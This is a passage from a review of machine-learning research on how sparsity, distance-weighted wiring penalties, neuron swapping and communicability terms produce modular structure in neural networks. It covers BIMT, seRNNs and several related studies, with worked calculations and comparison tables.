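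Even a lead of 0.006 would be enough if the scores were exact, but they contain noise. He and colleagues show that the strength of a unit's signal depends on the difference between a and b, and is close to zero for some pairs. Each unit also adds unwanted terms, which largely cancel only when many units are added together. Their analysis covers networks with one hidden layer, but similar noise could explain why two modules were often not enough for Liu and colleagues' network.

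Liu and colleagues compare the three modules to a majority vote that corrects errors, but the comparison is only partly right. If each module could usually find the answer alone, the other two would often agree on it after one was removed, and accuracy would not drop to 15%. The knockout results fit better with a vote in which each module gives partial support to many candidates and only the total clearly favors one.

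Networks trained without BIMT also divide the task among several circles. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained ordinary networks on addition modulo 59 and found that three to five circles remained after training. When they kept only one circle, the network couldn't do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that the correct answer's lead over other answers grows as networks learn more frequencies. BIMT adds a layout in which the circles are easy to see, whereas researchers usually need further analysis of the embeddings to find them.

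The three modules are also not functional modules, because they all serve the same ability. A double dissociation is impossible with only one task. Liu and colleagues did not compare the knockouts with removing random groups of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage was specific to these modules.

Some of the damage may come from a lack of spare capacity. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. All the rules that succeeded led to the same circle-based method, but it used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer with one rule and 254 with another. Deleting units did less harm to the more widely spread circuits, while more of the least useful units could be pruned from the more concentrated ones. BIMT's penalty also favours small circuits, which are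 easier to read but probably easier to break.

### Permutations of four objects

The 24 ways to rearrange four objects form the permutation group S₄. The network received two rearrangements and had to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. BIMT reached 100% accuracy with only nine active embedding units.

One of the nine was a sign unit, which had the value 1 for even rearrangements and −1 for odd ones. A rearrangement is even if it takes an even number of two-object swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. The sign of a combined rearrangement follows from the signs of its two parts, so knowing those signs rules out 12 of the 24 possible answers. The other active units responded to sets of rearrangements called subgroups and cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the third place.

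Liu and colleagues point out that nine is also the number of entries in a 3 × 3 matrix, and that such matrices can represent all the rearrangements in S₄. An earlier theory of how networks learn these groups would predict this match. But when they tried in their appendix to convert the matrices into the learned embeddings by a linear transformation, the best fit left 56% of the embeddings' squared size unexplained. They suggest that the network combines several representations, in which case the match in number may be a coincidence.

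Sign units and coset units also appear without a length penalty. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found both in networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects, and every model trained had at least two sign units. As with addition, BIMT seems mainly to have made a familiar solution easier to find.

### A small transformer and handwritten digits

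The remaining two tasks were closer to ordinary machine learning. In one, Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, on a very simple form of in-context learning, which means working out a rule from an example in the input. The network received a number x₁, the product y₁ = w × x₁ and a new number x, and had to predict w × x without being given w.

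The final network was sparse and predicted well, but no single unit fully determined w. Pairs of units contained information about w in a nonlinear form. In another version of the task, x₁ could be close to zero, and the network predicted poorly for such values, which is unsurprising because it has to divide y₁ by x₁ to find w.

Transformers restrict which units can be swapped. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, are divided into heads. Units can only be swapped within the same head, although whole heads can also be swapped. Residual connections, which carry signals past a layer and add them back afterwards, require many layers to keep their units in the same order, so a swap in one of these layers has to be made in all of them, even if it shortens the wiring in only one. Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalization, which rescales the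 signals in a layer and conflicts with sparsity. This worked in a transformer with two layers, but large language models generally need some form of normalization to train reliably.

For the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the researchers arranged each layer as a two-dimensional sheet and stacked the sheets in three-dimensional space, with the input pixels fixed in place. In the preprint, accuracy was 98.5% without BIMT and 98.0% with it, which would mean 150 and 200 errors, respectively, on the 10,000 images of the standard test set. In the journal version, accuracy averaged over five runs was 98.5% without BIMT and 98.2% with it, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

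The network dropped its connections to pixels near the edge, which are always blank. Most weights in the middle layer became negative and most in the last layer became positive, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a digit partly by the absence of patterns that don't belong to it. The swaps placed the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. But Liu and colleagues did not identify modules for particular digits, and the network's Q of 0.238 is well below the values for addition and permutations.

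### Small changes and larger networks

The modules in a BIMT drawing depend partly on chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the addition experiment after adding random noise, with a standard deviation of one millionth, to the same starting weights. The modules mostly stayed in the same places, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different. Larger changes to the starting weights produced a variety of layouts, though all had a similar tree shape and many repeated a pattern in which three units in one layer fed a single unit in the next.

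Liu and colleagues suspect that training has many branching points where a tiny difference can lead to another solution. Swapping neurons may add more. If two swaps would shorten the connections by almost the same amount, a difference of one millionth could decide which one is made, and later training would build on the result. Anyone using a drawing of the trained network to inspect or edit it would therefore have to study each trained copy separately.

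The number of modules was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as further support for majority voting. An odd number of voters prevents ties when each voter picks one of two options. But an odd number has no obvious advantage when modules give graded scores to 59 options, so the pattern is weak evidence for voting.

The preprint calls all of these tasks "small-scale toy problems" and leaves open whether the method would work on larger ones. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor, usually within minutes and never for more than two hours. The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* names scalability and sensitivity to small changes as its two major concerns. It adds that swapping takes extra computation and that a drawing of the connections is useful only for small networks. The второй limitation is serious because a readable drawing is the method's main product. For larger models,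 the paper proposes dividing complicated modules into simpler submodules. For sensitivity, it calls for a theory for determining when two different drawings show essentially the same network.

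## Sparsity, distance or placement: which ingredient produces the modules

BIMT changes ordinary training in three ways. Its penalty removes connections, it penalizes long connections more than short ones, and swapping exchanges the positions of units. Any of these could produce the modules. Knowing which one does is useful in practice because an L1 penalty is much easier to add to a large model than positions and swaps.

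A small example shows what distance can do that an L1 penalty can't. Suppose two inputs, p and q, always have the same value, and two outputs both have to equal that value. The network can draw on the inputs in any proportion:

y₁ = a × p + (1 − a) × q
y₂ = b × p + (1 − b) × q

For any a and b between 0 and 1, the L1 penalty is 2, so it doesn't favour any division of labour. A penalty on squared weights is lowest when a and b are both 0.5, which connects everything to everything. Now put p and y₁ at the left end of a line of length 1, and q and y₂ at the right end, with a gap of 0.1 between the layers. The wiring cost is

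0.2 + (1 − a) + b

The distance-weighted penalty is 1.2 for the even mixture and 0.2 when y₁ uses only p and y₂ uses only q. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, but weighting it by distance favors the second, which removes two connections and splits the network into two parts.

Placement matters when units carry different information. If p and q differed, each output might need a particular one of them, and moving units would be the only way to shorten the wiring without changing the network's answers.

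A small test by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained networks with different combinations of the three ingredients to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃, then tracked the error as they deleted weights, smallest first. The length penalty gave the best results with or without swapping, and an L1 penalty alone did worse, so distance seems to have reduced the number of connections needed. Swapping seems to have improved the layout. In the drawings, the length penalty without swapping left some long connections, while full BIMT, which includes swapping, produced two clear parallel modules.

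### Five training regimes on one task

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compares the same five regimes to test whether BIMT makes circuits easier for a program to find in a network that classifies MNIST digits. Circuits are small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, and researchers who study the inner workings of networks often look for them.

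The two behaviours were detecting closed circles and detecting straight lines. For closed circles, the program ran the network on an 8 and a 3, which look similar except that the 3 has no closed circle. It copied the activity of one unit at a time from the run with the 8 into the run with the 3, and measured how close this brought the outputs to those for the 8. The units in each layer that brought them closest formed the circuit. For straight lines, it used pairs such as 4 and 9.

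In the table, the logit difference is the gap between the raw outputs of the circuit and those of the full network, so lower is better. Sparsity ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a circuit with fewer connections.

| Regime | Circles: logit difference | Circles: time (s) | Circles: sparsity | Lines: logit difference | Lines: time (s) | Lines: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 93.8 | 0.986 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 84.5 | 0.984 |
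| L1 with length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 94.3 | 0.982 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 86.5 | 0.981 |
| L1 with swapping | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 94.8 | 0.963 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 86.9 | 0.958 |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 94.3 | 0.955 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 86.1 | 0.956 |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 95.4 | 0.864 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.5 | 0.864 |

BIMT clearly beats the plain L1 penalty on circles. On lines, their scores are almost the same, with overlapping intervals. Most of the improvement over the unpenalized network comes with the L1 penalty alone. However, unpenalized networks may also have larger raw outputs, which would inflate their differences.

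Nainani trained only one network per regime. The intervals come from 50 random samples of 500 images, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the networks were trained again. Comparing plain L1 with and without swaps gives a rough idea. Neither the L1 penalty nor the circuit search depends on the order of the units, so apart from minor disturbances at each swap, these two regimes should be the same method run twice. Their scores still differ by 0.39 on circles and 0.31 on lines, in opposite directions. BIMT's lead of 1.07 over plain L1 on circles is well above these differences, but its lead of 0.52 over the length penalty without swaps is not much larger.

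The length penalty produced the sparsest circuits on both tasks, but the comparison with L1 may not be fair. In Liu and colleagues' plain L1 version, layers have no width, so with a gap of 0.5 between layers, the penalty multiplies the size of every weight by 0.5. In layers of width 2, the average horizontal distance between two random points is 0.67. Adding the gap gives an average multiplier of 1.17 under the length penalty. If Nainani followed this recipe with the same λ, BIMT penalized the average weight more than twice as heavily as L1 did, and a stronger L1 penalty might have produced equally sparse circuits.

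The gain in speed is slight. Discovery times within each task differ by at most 2.4 seconds, or less than 3%. Swapping also made training much slower and raised its memory use to almost 1.5 times that of the other methods.

### The same number of connections, but shorter

Fixing the number of connections is a cleaner way to separate distance from sparsity. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) did this in recurrent networks with one hidden layer of 131 units. The hidden layer had less than 10% of its possible connections, and training kept the number fixed by repeatedly replacing weak connections with equally many new ones. Each unit had a random but permanent position on a circle, which also rules out placement as an explanation for any modules.

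One set of networks was trained for accuracy alone. For the other, the training objective included a penalty for wiring cost, weighted by η, and the program chose new connections with probability inversely proportional to their length. The experiment therefore tests a length penalty and a preference for short new connections together.

The tasks were to divide videos of hand gestures into phases, classify handwritten digits read one row of pixels at a time, and recognize activities such as walking or lying down from body sensors. Zhang and colleagues generally found higher test accuracy with the wiring cost than without it, across four types of recurrent network and three methods of rewiring. They also report that the wiring cost can improve on L1 and squared-weight penalties. They suggest that geometry narrows the search for good weights, partly by removing the symmetries that make many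 networks equivalent.

On the activity task, as the penalty strength η increased from 0.00001 to 0.01, accuracy rose at first or stayed high, then fell. Modularity Q and the clustering coefficient peaked near the range of η with the best accuracy, then also fell. In other experiments, the units had the positions of neurons in *C. elegans* or in the larva of *Ciona intestinalis*, a sea squirt. An intermediate η gave both high accuracy and a mix of connection lengths similar to the animal's. Stronger penalties made the mix less similar, which fits Kaiser and Hilgetag's finding that nervous systems use more wire than necessary.

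Since the number of connections stayed the same, sparsity can't explain the rise in Q. Geometry can, though. One network in the paper had 1,500 connections and split into four modules when trained with the wiring cost. Take a ring of 131 units with about as many connections, in which every unit connects only to its nearest neighbours. Cutting it into r equal arcs gives

Q ≈ 1 − 0.048r − 1/r

This is highest, at about 0.56, for four or five arcs, so short wiring on a circle would produce roughly the observed number of modules even if every part of the network did the same job.

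Zhang and colleagues therefore also removed each module and measured the relative change in accuracy for each of the seven activities. In their example, removing a module almost eliminated the network's ability to recognize some activities but had little effect on others. They summarized the results with two measures. Task variance is high when removing one module affects some activities much more than others, and module variance is high when an activity depends on some modules much more than on others. Both were significantly higher on average with the wiring cost, under all three rewiring methods.

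These measures depend on the amount of damage as well as on how selective it is. If removing a large module lowers accuracy by 90 percentage points on one activity and 10 on another, the standard deviation is 40 points. If removing a small module lowers accuracy by 9 points and 1 point, the standard deviation is 4 points, although the damage is just as selective. Networks without the wiring cost had more modules, so each was smaller on average. Removing random groups of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from size.

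### Modules without positions

Penalizing the number of connections was enough to raise modularity in Clune and colleagues' simulated evolution, and two of their controls help to explain why. When they replaced the cost with random numbers, modularity didn't rise, so adding a second goal was not enough. They also made mutations remove connections up to ten times as often as they added them. This neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modular networks, so deletions had an effect only when selection favored them.

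The clearest evidence that sparsity can separate functions comes from *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026). The network had three hidden layers of 300 units, and the units had no spatial positions. It was trained to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time from two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b. Each function had its own outputs, but all five shared the hidden layers.

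After training, a program set each weight to zero in turn and measured the effect on each rule's outputs. For each rule, it selected the most important quarter of the weights in each layer, except those with almost no effect. When Shi and colleagues switched off all the other weights, the network largely kept its accuracy on the chosen rule and did worse on the others.

Isolating the weights that perform a single rule worked much better with a sparsity penalty. Without one, the selected weights made up about a quarter of the network and performed the rule incompletely. With a moderate L1 penalty, the selection contained far fewer weights and performed the rule almost as well as the full network. A score for how strongly important weights concentrate on individual rules was 0.28 in the third hidden layer without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak penalty and 0.88 with a penalty five times as strong.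 Doubling the stronger penalty brought no further gain. The first layer, whose features all the rules can use, stayed much less specialized.

A penalty on the square roots of the absolute weights worked about as well as L1, but one on squared weights left larger and less specialized sets. The example with inputs p and q suggests a reason, since penalizing squared weights favours spreading a signal over many connections.

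In the strongest test, Shi and colleagues combined the weights for two rules to compute a third, without any retraining. They used the weights for addition to compute a + b, then fed the result and a into the weights for multiplication. At moderate and strong penalties, the combined weights computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but it needed much larger sets of weights.

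These sets are not quite functional modules. Keeping a set shows that it is sufficient for a rule, but it doesn't show that removing the set would harm only that rule. The sets for different rules can overlap, and the method doesn't group them in a drawing. Accuracy also counts individual binary digits, so a network that has lost a rule can still get many of them right by guessing.

Noise can also produce modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on four tasks. Each output was a different function of just one input. A network can solve this with four separate channels, but it can also mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later. Training without noise, or with noise of constant size added to the units, produced mixed networks. When the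 noise grew with a unit's activity, the network split into four channels.

A mixed network relies on cancellation. The first output may receive signals about the second input along two paths, one positive and one negative, that add up to zero. Noise makes the cancellation inexact, so training can reduce the error by keeping the channels apart. Qian and colleagues derived a penalty that has much the same effect without any actual noise:

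penalty = Σ w² × h²

Here w is the weight of a connection and h is the activity of the unit that sends the signal. The penalty is largest when a very active unit has strong outgoing connections. It also produced four channels, as long as the units' outputs could keep growing with their inputs. The channels separated less clearly when the units' outputs levelled off. When the task required mixing two channels, the network mixed them only in the one layer where it had to.

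An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not separate the channels. Suppose two hidden units carry x₁ and x₂ with weights of 1. If they carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 instead, the sum of squared weights is still 2, so the penalty does not discourage mixing. The L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.83, so it should discourage mixing.

Qian and colleagues nevertheless classify a simple network trained with an L1 penalty as sparse and non-modular. The network had 4 inputs and 32 hidden units and was trained to reproduce its inputs. Their definition of modularity may explain part of the disagreement with Shi and colleagues. The solution that reproduces the inputs with the smallest L1 penalty uses one hidden unit for each input and leaves the other 28 idle. This keeps the inputs separate but doesn't create the groups of units that Qian and colleagues were looking for.

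Their own penalty needs a lot of data, because a network can learn that an output doesn't depend on an input only from examples that lie close together in every dimension. If one input needs 10 examples, four need at least 10,000 and eight at least 100 million. Experiments confirmed that the amount of data needed to form modules grows exponentially with the number of separate jobs. The penalty could therefore be impractical for a model with many abilities, unless the model could learn to separate them a few at a time.

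### Letting units choose their positions

Swapping only lets units exchange a fixed set of positions. A more flexible approach trains the positions along with the weights, but moving every unit to the same point then makes all connection lengths zero, regardless of which units are connected.

Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks*, prevented this collapse by making units repel each other. Each unit has a position on a two-dimensional sheet. For each penalized layer, the training cost includes

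(1/N) × Σ distance × |w| + 3 × (1/N²) × Σ e^(−distance)

N is the number of units in the layer. The left sum covers the layer's incoming connections, and the right sum covers all pairs of units within the layer. The repulsion term e^(−distance) is 1 for two units in the same place, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.05 at distance 3. The units used an S-shaped activation function instead of the usual max(0, x). With max(0, x), training could shrink the penalized weights and enlarge others to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the layout.

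The network had to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. After training, a program worked backwards from the outputs, assigning each unit in the later layers to the task to which its outgoing connections were strongest. It then tested each task using only the units assigned to it. When the input showed both images side by side, the spatial network kept its average accuracy of 92%, while an ordinary network fell from 92% to 80%. When the images were added together pixel by pixel, the spatial network stayed at 89% and the ordinary one fell from 88% to 70%. When the input contained only one image at a time, the spatial network fell from 92% to 84% and the ordinary one from 92% to 33%.

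This is good evidence that the spatial network separated the tasks, but it doesn't show that distance was the cause. The ordinary network had no penalty of any kind, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that an L1 penalty might have produced much of the same separation. The groups were also hard to find without knowing which outputs belonged to which task. Wołczyk and colleagues tried a standard method for finding groups in the connections, and it failed completely.

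Positions can also replace the weights. *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which the strength of a connection is one divided by its length, and each unit has an adjustable setting that makes its signals positive or negative. Training moves the units and never adjusts a weight directly. With 2,048 hidden units, the network needs 10,576 adjustable numbers instead of about 1.6 million. It classified 92.2% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.5% for an ordinary network of the same size. An ordinary network with 14 hidden units, which has about as many adjustable numbers as the position-trained network, scored 94.3%.

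This design creates no pressure to shorten connections. Length times weight is always 1, so the wiring cost equals the number of connections, wherever the units are. No weight can reach zero either, because no distance is infinite. Erb and colleagues removed 80% of the connections during training with almost no loss of accuracy, but they did not measure modularity. Learned positions alone therefore provide neither of the other two ingredients, sparsity and a penalty on length.

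### What distance adds to sparsity

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) penalizes distance but also makes it useful. Its units communicate through brief pulses, as neurons do, and a pulse takes longer to reach a more distant unit. The task is to recognize spoken digits, where timing carries information, so keeping some units far apart can help. Training adjusts the two-dimensional positions of 128 hidden units (256 coordinates) instead of a separate delay for each of 16,384 possible connections.

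One study compared an L1 penalty with one that also multiplied each weight by its length. The length penalty affected only the weights, so it couldn't move the units closer together. The study also divided all lengths by their average, which keeps the overall strength of the two penalties comparable. The comparison of BIMT with plain L1 seems to lack this control.

Averaged over 20 runs, modularity rose with every increase in penalty strength when the penalty included length. With plain L1, it peaked before the strongest setting, whether or not the units had positions. But at the strongest setting, removing the recurrent connections from the plain L1 networks did not reduce accuracy, whereas the networks with the length penalty still used theirs. This partly explains the difference in modularity at that setting. Plain L1 also produced more clustering than the length penalty did, so penalizing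 length doesn't increase every kind of local structure.

Even without a penalty, learned positions encouraged local wiring. When Mészáros and colleagues deleted the longest connections, networks with positions lost less accuracy than networks with freely adjustable delays. The remaining connections were also more modular, whereas modularity in the networks without positions rose only about as much as in a random network. Distance can therefore shape a network by affecting what it computes, as well as through a penalty on long connections.

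The more distinctive effect of a distance penalty is to make location meaningful. An L1 penalty can separate the weights for two tasks, but it leaves them scattered, so a researcher has to test them to find out which task each serves. In the speech networks, a simple formula could predict a hidden unit's position from its incoming weights, and the predictions were best under a strong length penalty. Inputs for similar sound frequencies connected most strongly to similar places. A researcher can use such a map to see where a kind of input goes, but not what the units there do with it. Mészáros and colleagues say that the exact roles of their clusters remain unclear.

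## Recurrent networks in space with a communicability term

A length penalty treats two equally long connections alike, even if one joins units that can already reach each other by many other routes and the other is the only link between two parts of the network. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues took those routes into account in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Their spatially embedded recurrent neural network (seRNN) has a penalty on the connections among its recurrent units:

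penalty = Σ |w| × d × C

The first two factors are the wiring cost, and C is the communicability of the two units, a measure of how easily signals pass between them by all routes. The units have fixed positions on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. If neighbours are 1 apart, opposite corners are 6.4 apart, so a connection between corners is penalised 6.4 times as much as one between neighbours with the same weight and communicability.

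### Counting every route between two units

Estrada and Hatano introduced communicability in *Communicability in complex networks* (2007). It counts every walk between two units, where a walk is any route along the connections, including one that visits a unit more than once. Signals can take these longer routes, though studies of networks often consider only the shortest path. Communicability divides the number of walks with k steps by k! (1 × 2 × … × k), so longer walks count less.

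Crofts and Higham (2008), in *Communicability in complex brain networks*, extended the measure to weighted connections, because they wanted to apply it to brain scans without rounding every weight to 0 or 1. In their version, each walk contributes the product of the weights along it. A unit with very large weights would then dominate the results, so they first divide each weight by the strengths of its two units:

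a = |w| / √(s₁ × s₂)

A unit's strength, s, is the total weight of its connections. If A is the table of all these normalized weights, the communicability of two different units is their entry in

A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 + …

Apart from the diagonal, this is the matrix exponential of A. An seRNN has to recalculate it throughout training, which takes a lot of computation in large networks.

If three units form a path, a–b–c, and both connections have weight 1, the units' strengths are 1, 2 and 1, so each normalized weight is 1/√2, or 0.707. The direct step from a to b contributes 0.707 to C(a,b). Three-step walks, such as a–b–c–b, add 0.118 and longer ones add 0.006, so C(a,b) is about 0.83. Units a and c have no direct connection, but the two-step walk through b contributes 0.25 and longer walks add 0.02, so C(a,c) is about 0.27.

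### Which connections survive

If all three units are 1 apart, the penalty multiplies a small new weight added to a–c during training by 0.27, and a small extra weight added to a–b by 0.83. It therefore penalises a new link less when the units it connects communicate poorly.

The link is penalized more heavily as it grows, because it improves communication between its own ends. With a weight of 1 on all three connections, every pair has a communicability of 0.70. The total penalty has risen 27%, from 1.66 to 2.11, while an L1 penalty would have risen from 2 to 3. Part of the difference comes from the normalization. Unit a now divides its strength between two partners, so its connection to b is a smaller share of that strength and is penalized less than before.

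*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) uses raw weights in its own communication penalty, which covers walks of one to ten steps. It avoids normalized weights because they would let a network lower the penalty by increasing the number used for normalization, without removing any route. The factor |w| limits this in an seRNN, since larger weights also increase the penalty.

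In a network with two groups of four units, suppose every unit has a connection of weight 1 to each of the others in its group, and one more connection of weight 1 bridges the groups. Two units in the same group that are not on the bridge have a communicability of 0.48, but the two ends of the bridge have only 0.28, because no other path joins the groups. The bridge could therefore be 1.7 times as long as a connection between two such units and receive the same penalty. The penalty is largest for long connections inside a well-connected group, where signals have many other routes. It tends to remove those first and keep short connections and the occasional long bridge.

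This should help keep paths short, but it doesn't obviously help create modules. Two ordinary units in different groups have a communicability of only 0.005, so a weak new link between the groups adds almost nothing to the penalty at first. The distance term discourages such links, but only if the groups are far apart.

The communicability term also weakens the pressure towards sparsity. A connection's own weight contributes to C, and this part of the penalty grows with w², much like a penalty on squared weights. In a network of 100 units with equal connections between all pairs, every pair has a communicability of about 0.017. The connections then differ only in distance, so distance probably accounts for most of the early pruning.

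### Two thousand networks and one choice

Achterberg and colleagues tested the penalty on a short memory task. A goal appears in one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps, then disappears for 10. Two possible moves then appear for another 20 steps, and the network has to choose the one that leads closer to the goal. It needs to remember the goal and combine it with the options, since the same move may be correct for one goal and wrong for another.

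They trained 1,000 seRNNs and 1,000 networks with an L1 penalty, each with 100 recurrent units, over a range of penalty strengths. The seRNNs had higher modularity Q (Cohen's d = 1.07) and higher small-worldness (d = 0.59). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen seRNN would be more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network about 78% of the time, and would have higher small-worldness about 66% of the time. The two kinds of network differ clearly but overlap a good deal. Short connections alone would also produce some of the rise in Q.

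High accuracy, modularity and small-worldness appeared together only within a limited range of penalty strengths. A weak penalty hardly changes the wiring, and a strong one removes connections needed for the task. Anyone using the method on a new task would therefore have to search for a strength that produces all three, which may not exist.

### What the units respond to

Achterberg and colleagues also measured how much each unit's activity depended on the goal and on the choice options. In seRNNs, the units with the most information about the goal were clustered in space, while information about the choices was spread across the network. This may be because the network has to hold the goal through the delay, and short loops between neighbours can keep activity going with little wiring. The options stay visible until the decision, so the network has less need to store them.

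The cluster is not a separate "goal module", though. If each unit responded only to the goal or only to the choices, the correlation between the two response strengths across units would be close to −1. The median correlation was about −0.06 in the seRNNs and −0.30 in the L1 networks, so how strongly a seRNN unit responded to the goal was typically almost unrelated to how strongly it responded to the choices.

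The penalty raised modularity (Q) but made units less specialized, which is discouraging for anyone who wants each module to do one job. The task may be partly responsible, because it requires only one ability, and the correct move depends on the combination of goal and options, so some units have to respond to both. A task with separable parts would be a fairer test of whether the penalty can separate them.

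### Entropy as a description of the wiring

Two networks with the same Q can distribute their weights very differently. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, compared seRNNs and L1 networks by the Shannon entropy of their weights. This entropy is calculated from each weight's share of the total, and it is low when a few connections have most of the weight. Four connections with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits. If one has 97% of the weight and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

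Sheeran and colleagues used two kinds of network, again with 100 recurrent units on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. Rate networks, whose units send ordinary numbers, learned the one-choice task with over 90% accuracy. Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses, had to recognize spoken digits in English and German. Their accuracy was above 45%, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 answers. For each type of penalty, Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 rate networks and 100 spiking networks at gradually increasing strengths.

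In both kinds of network, the seRNN penalty produced higher modularity and lower entropy than L1 did. More modular seRNNs also had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. The spiking network result shows that the rise in modularity doesn't depend on one task or one type of unit.

Sheeran and colleagues conclude that seRNNs occupy a much smaller range of modular arrangements than L1 networks. Entropy alone can't establish this, because it measures how unevenly one network divides its weight but doesn't measure which units the strong connections join. If each unit's weights were reassigned to different partners, the entropy would stay the same but the modules could disappear. A hundred networks could all have low entropy and completely different wiring. Showing that seRNNs resemble one another would require comparing the trained networks directly, after allowing for reflections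 of the grid, which leave every distance unchanged.

The correlation between connection weight and length is the better evidence for a specific kind of wiring. In an example seRNN, it was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, and the L1 network had no such relationship. The final correlation is rather weak for a network with an explicit penalty on length, so some long connections could still be strong. That the correlation weakened suggests the network came to rely on some of them as it learned.

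Sheeran and colleagues also examined the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights, which describe how the connections change particular patterns of activity at each step. A pattern with a real eigenvalue grows, shrinks or flips its sign. Complex eigenvalues make activity rotate among patterns, which produces oscillations. As the penalty became stronger, the eigenvalues of seRNNs lost their imaginary parts and spread along the real line, which gives a network a wider mix of patterns that fade quickly and patterns that fade slowly.

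The proposed explanation is that the connection from i to j is as long as the one from j to i, so the penalty pushes the two weights towards the same value, and a symmetric weight matrix has only real eigenvalues. This explanation is incomplete, because the penalty ignores signs. Two units connected by weights of 1 and 1 have eigenvalues of 1 and −1. Changing one of the weights to −1 leaves the penalty the same but makes the eigenvalues imaginary. Something besides the penalty must make the signs match, perhaps the task or the way training begins.

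### Distance without communicability

To separate the effects of the two terms, Sheeran and colleagues trained additional networks with a penalty on either weight times distance, Σ|w|d, or weight times communicability, Σ|w|C. The networks with the distance penalty alone had the lowest entropy of all, including the full seRNNs. This fits the calculation above, in which the communicability term favours spreading weight over many connections.

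The speech networks of Mészáros and colleagues, whose units learned their own positions, had a penalty on distance but none on communicability. Under strong penalties, the entropy of both their weights and their communicability was lower than in networks without the distance penalty, where the entropy of the weights rose. These results also show that a network can develop the concentrated communication pathways of an seRNN without a penalty on communication.

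These results suggest that the simpler wiring cost accounts for much of what makes seRNN wiring distinctive, so a researcher who mainly wants a compact layout could reasonably start with a distance penalty alone. The results don't rule out a separate contribution from communicability, because low entropy is not the same as modularity.

### Coordinates from real brains

A regular grid is a crude stand-in for a brain, and several groups have replaced it with measured positions. Rovný, Akarca and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*, used 246 units at the positions of 246 human brain regions. They kept the penalty on weight times distance but used communicability in a new way. Instead of penalizing it, they penalized the difference between the network's distribution of communicability values and the distribution in one person's brain scan:

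penalty = Σ |w| × d + difference between the two distributions

The difference is the earth mover's distance, which sorts both sets of values and averages the gaps between them. For the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in one network and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in another, it is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The networks learned the one-choice task perfectly, and their distributions moved close to the real one. But matching a distribution doesn't put the right values in the right places, because relabelling the units would leave the difference unchanged. Only the spatial distance term ties the wiring to the anatomy.

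*Cortically Embedded RNNs* (2025) places units at the centres of cortical areas in macaques and humans and penalizes distance along the folded surface of the cortex. Two areas on opposite sides of a fold are far apart by this measure, although a straight fibre between them could be short. Signals must also travel across the cortex, from sensory areas to the frontal eye fields. In the original seRNN, every unit received the inputs directly and contributed to the outputs, so information didn't have to travel between particular places.

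In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 312 units in their main networks the position of a single neuron in one mouse's visual cortex. Researchers had recorded the activity of these neurons and mapped their connections. Shakiba and colleagues compared eleven versions of the network on three tasks, with 20 runs each. The tasks were the one-choice task, judging which of two noisy signals is stronger, and remembering whether to respond or hold back. The table gives average accuracy for the five versions that started from standard initial weights and had no target based on brain wiring.

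| Penalty | Positions | One choice | Noisy signals | Respond or hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only (L1) | none | 0.625 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Weight × distance | grid | 0.628 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Weight × distance | mouse cortex | 0.787 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Weight × distance × communicability | grid | 0.624 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Weight × distance × communicability | mouse cortex | 0.628 | 0.812 | 0.939 |

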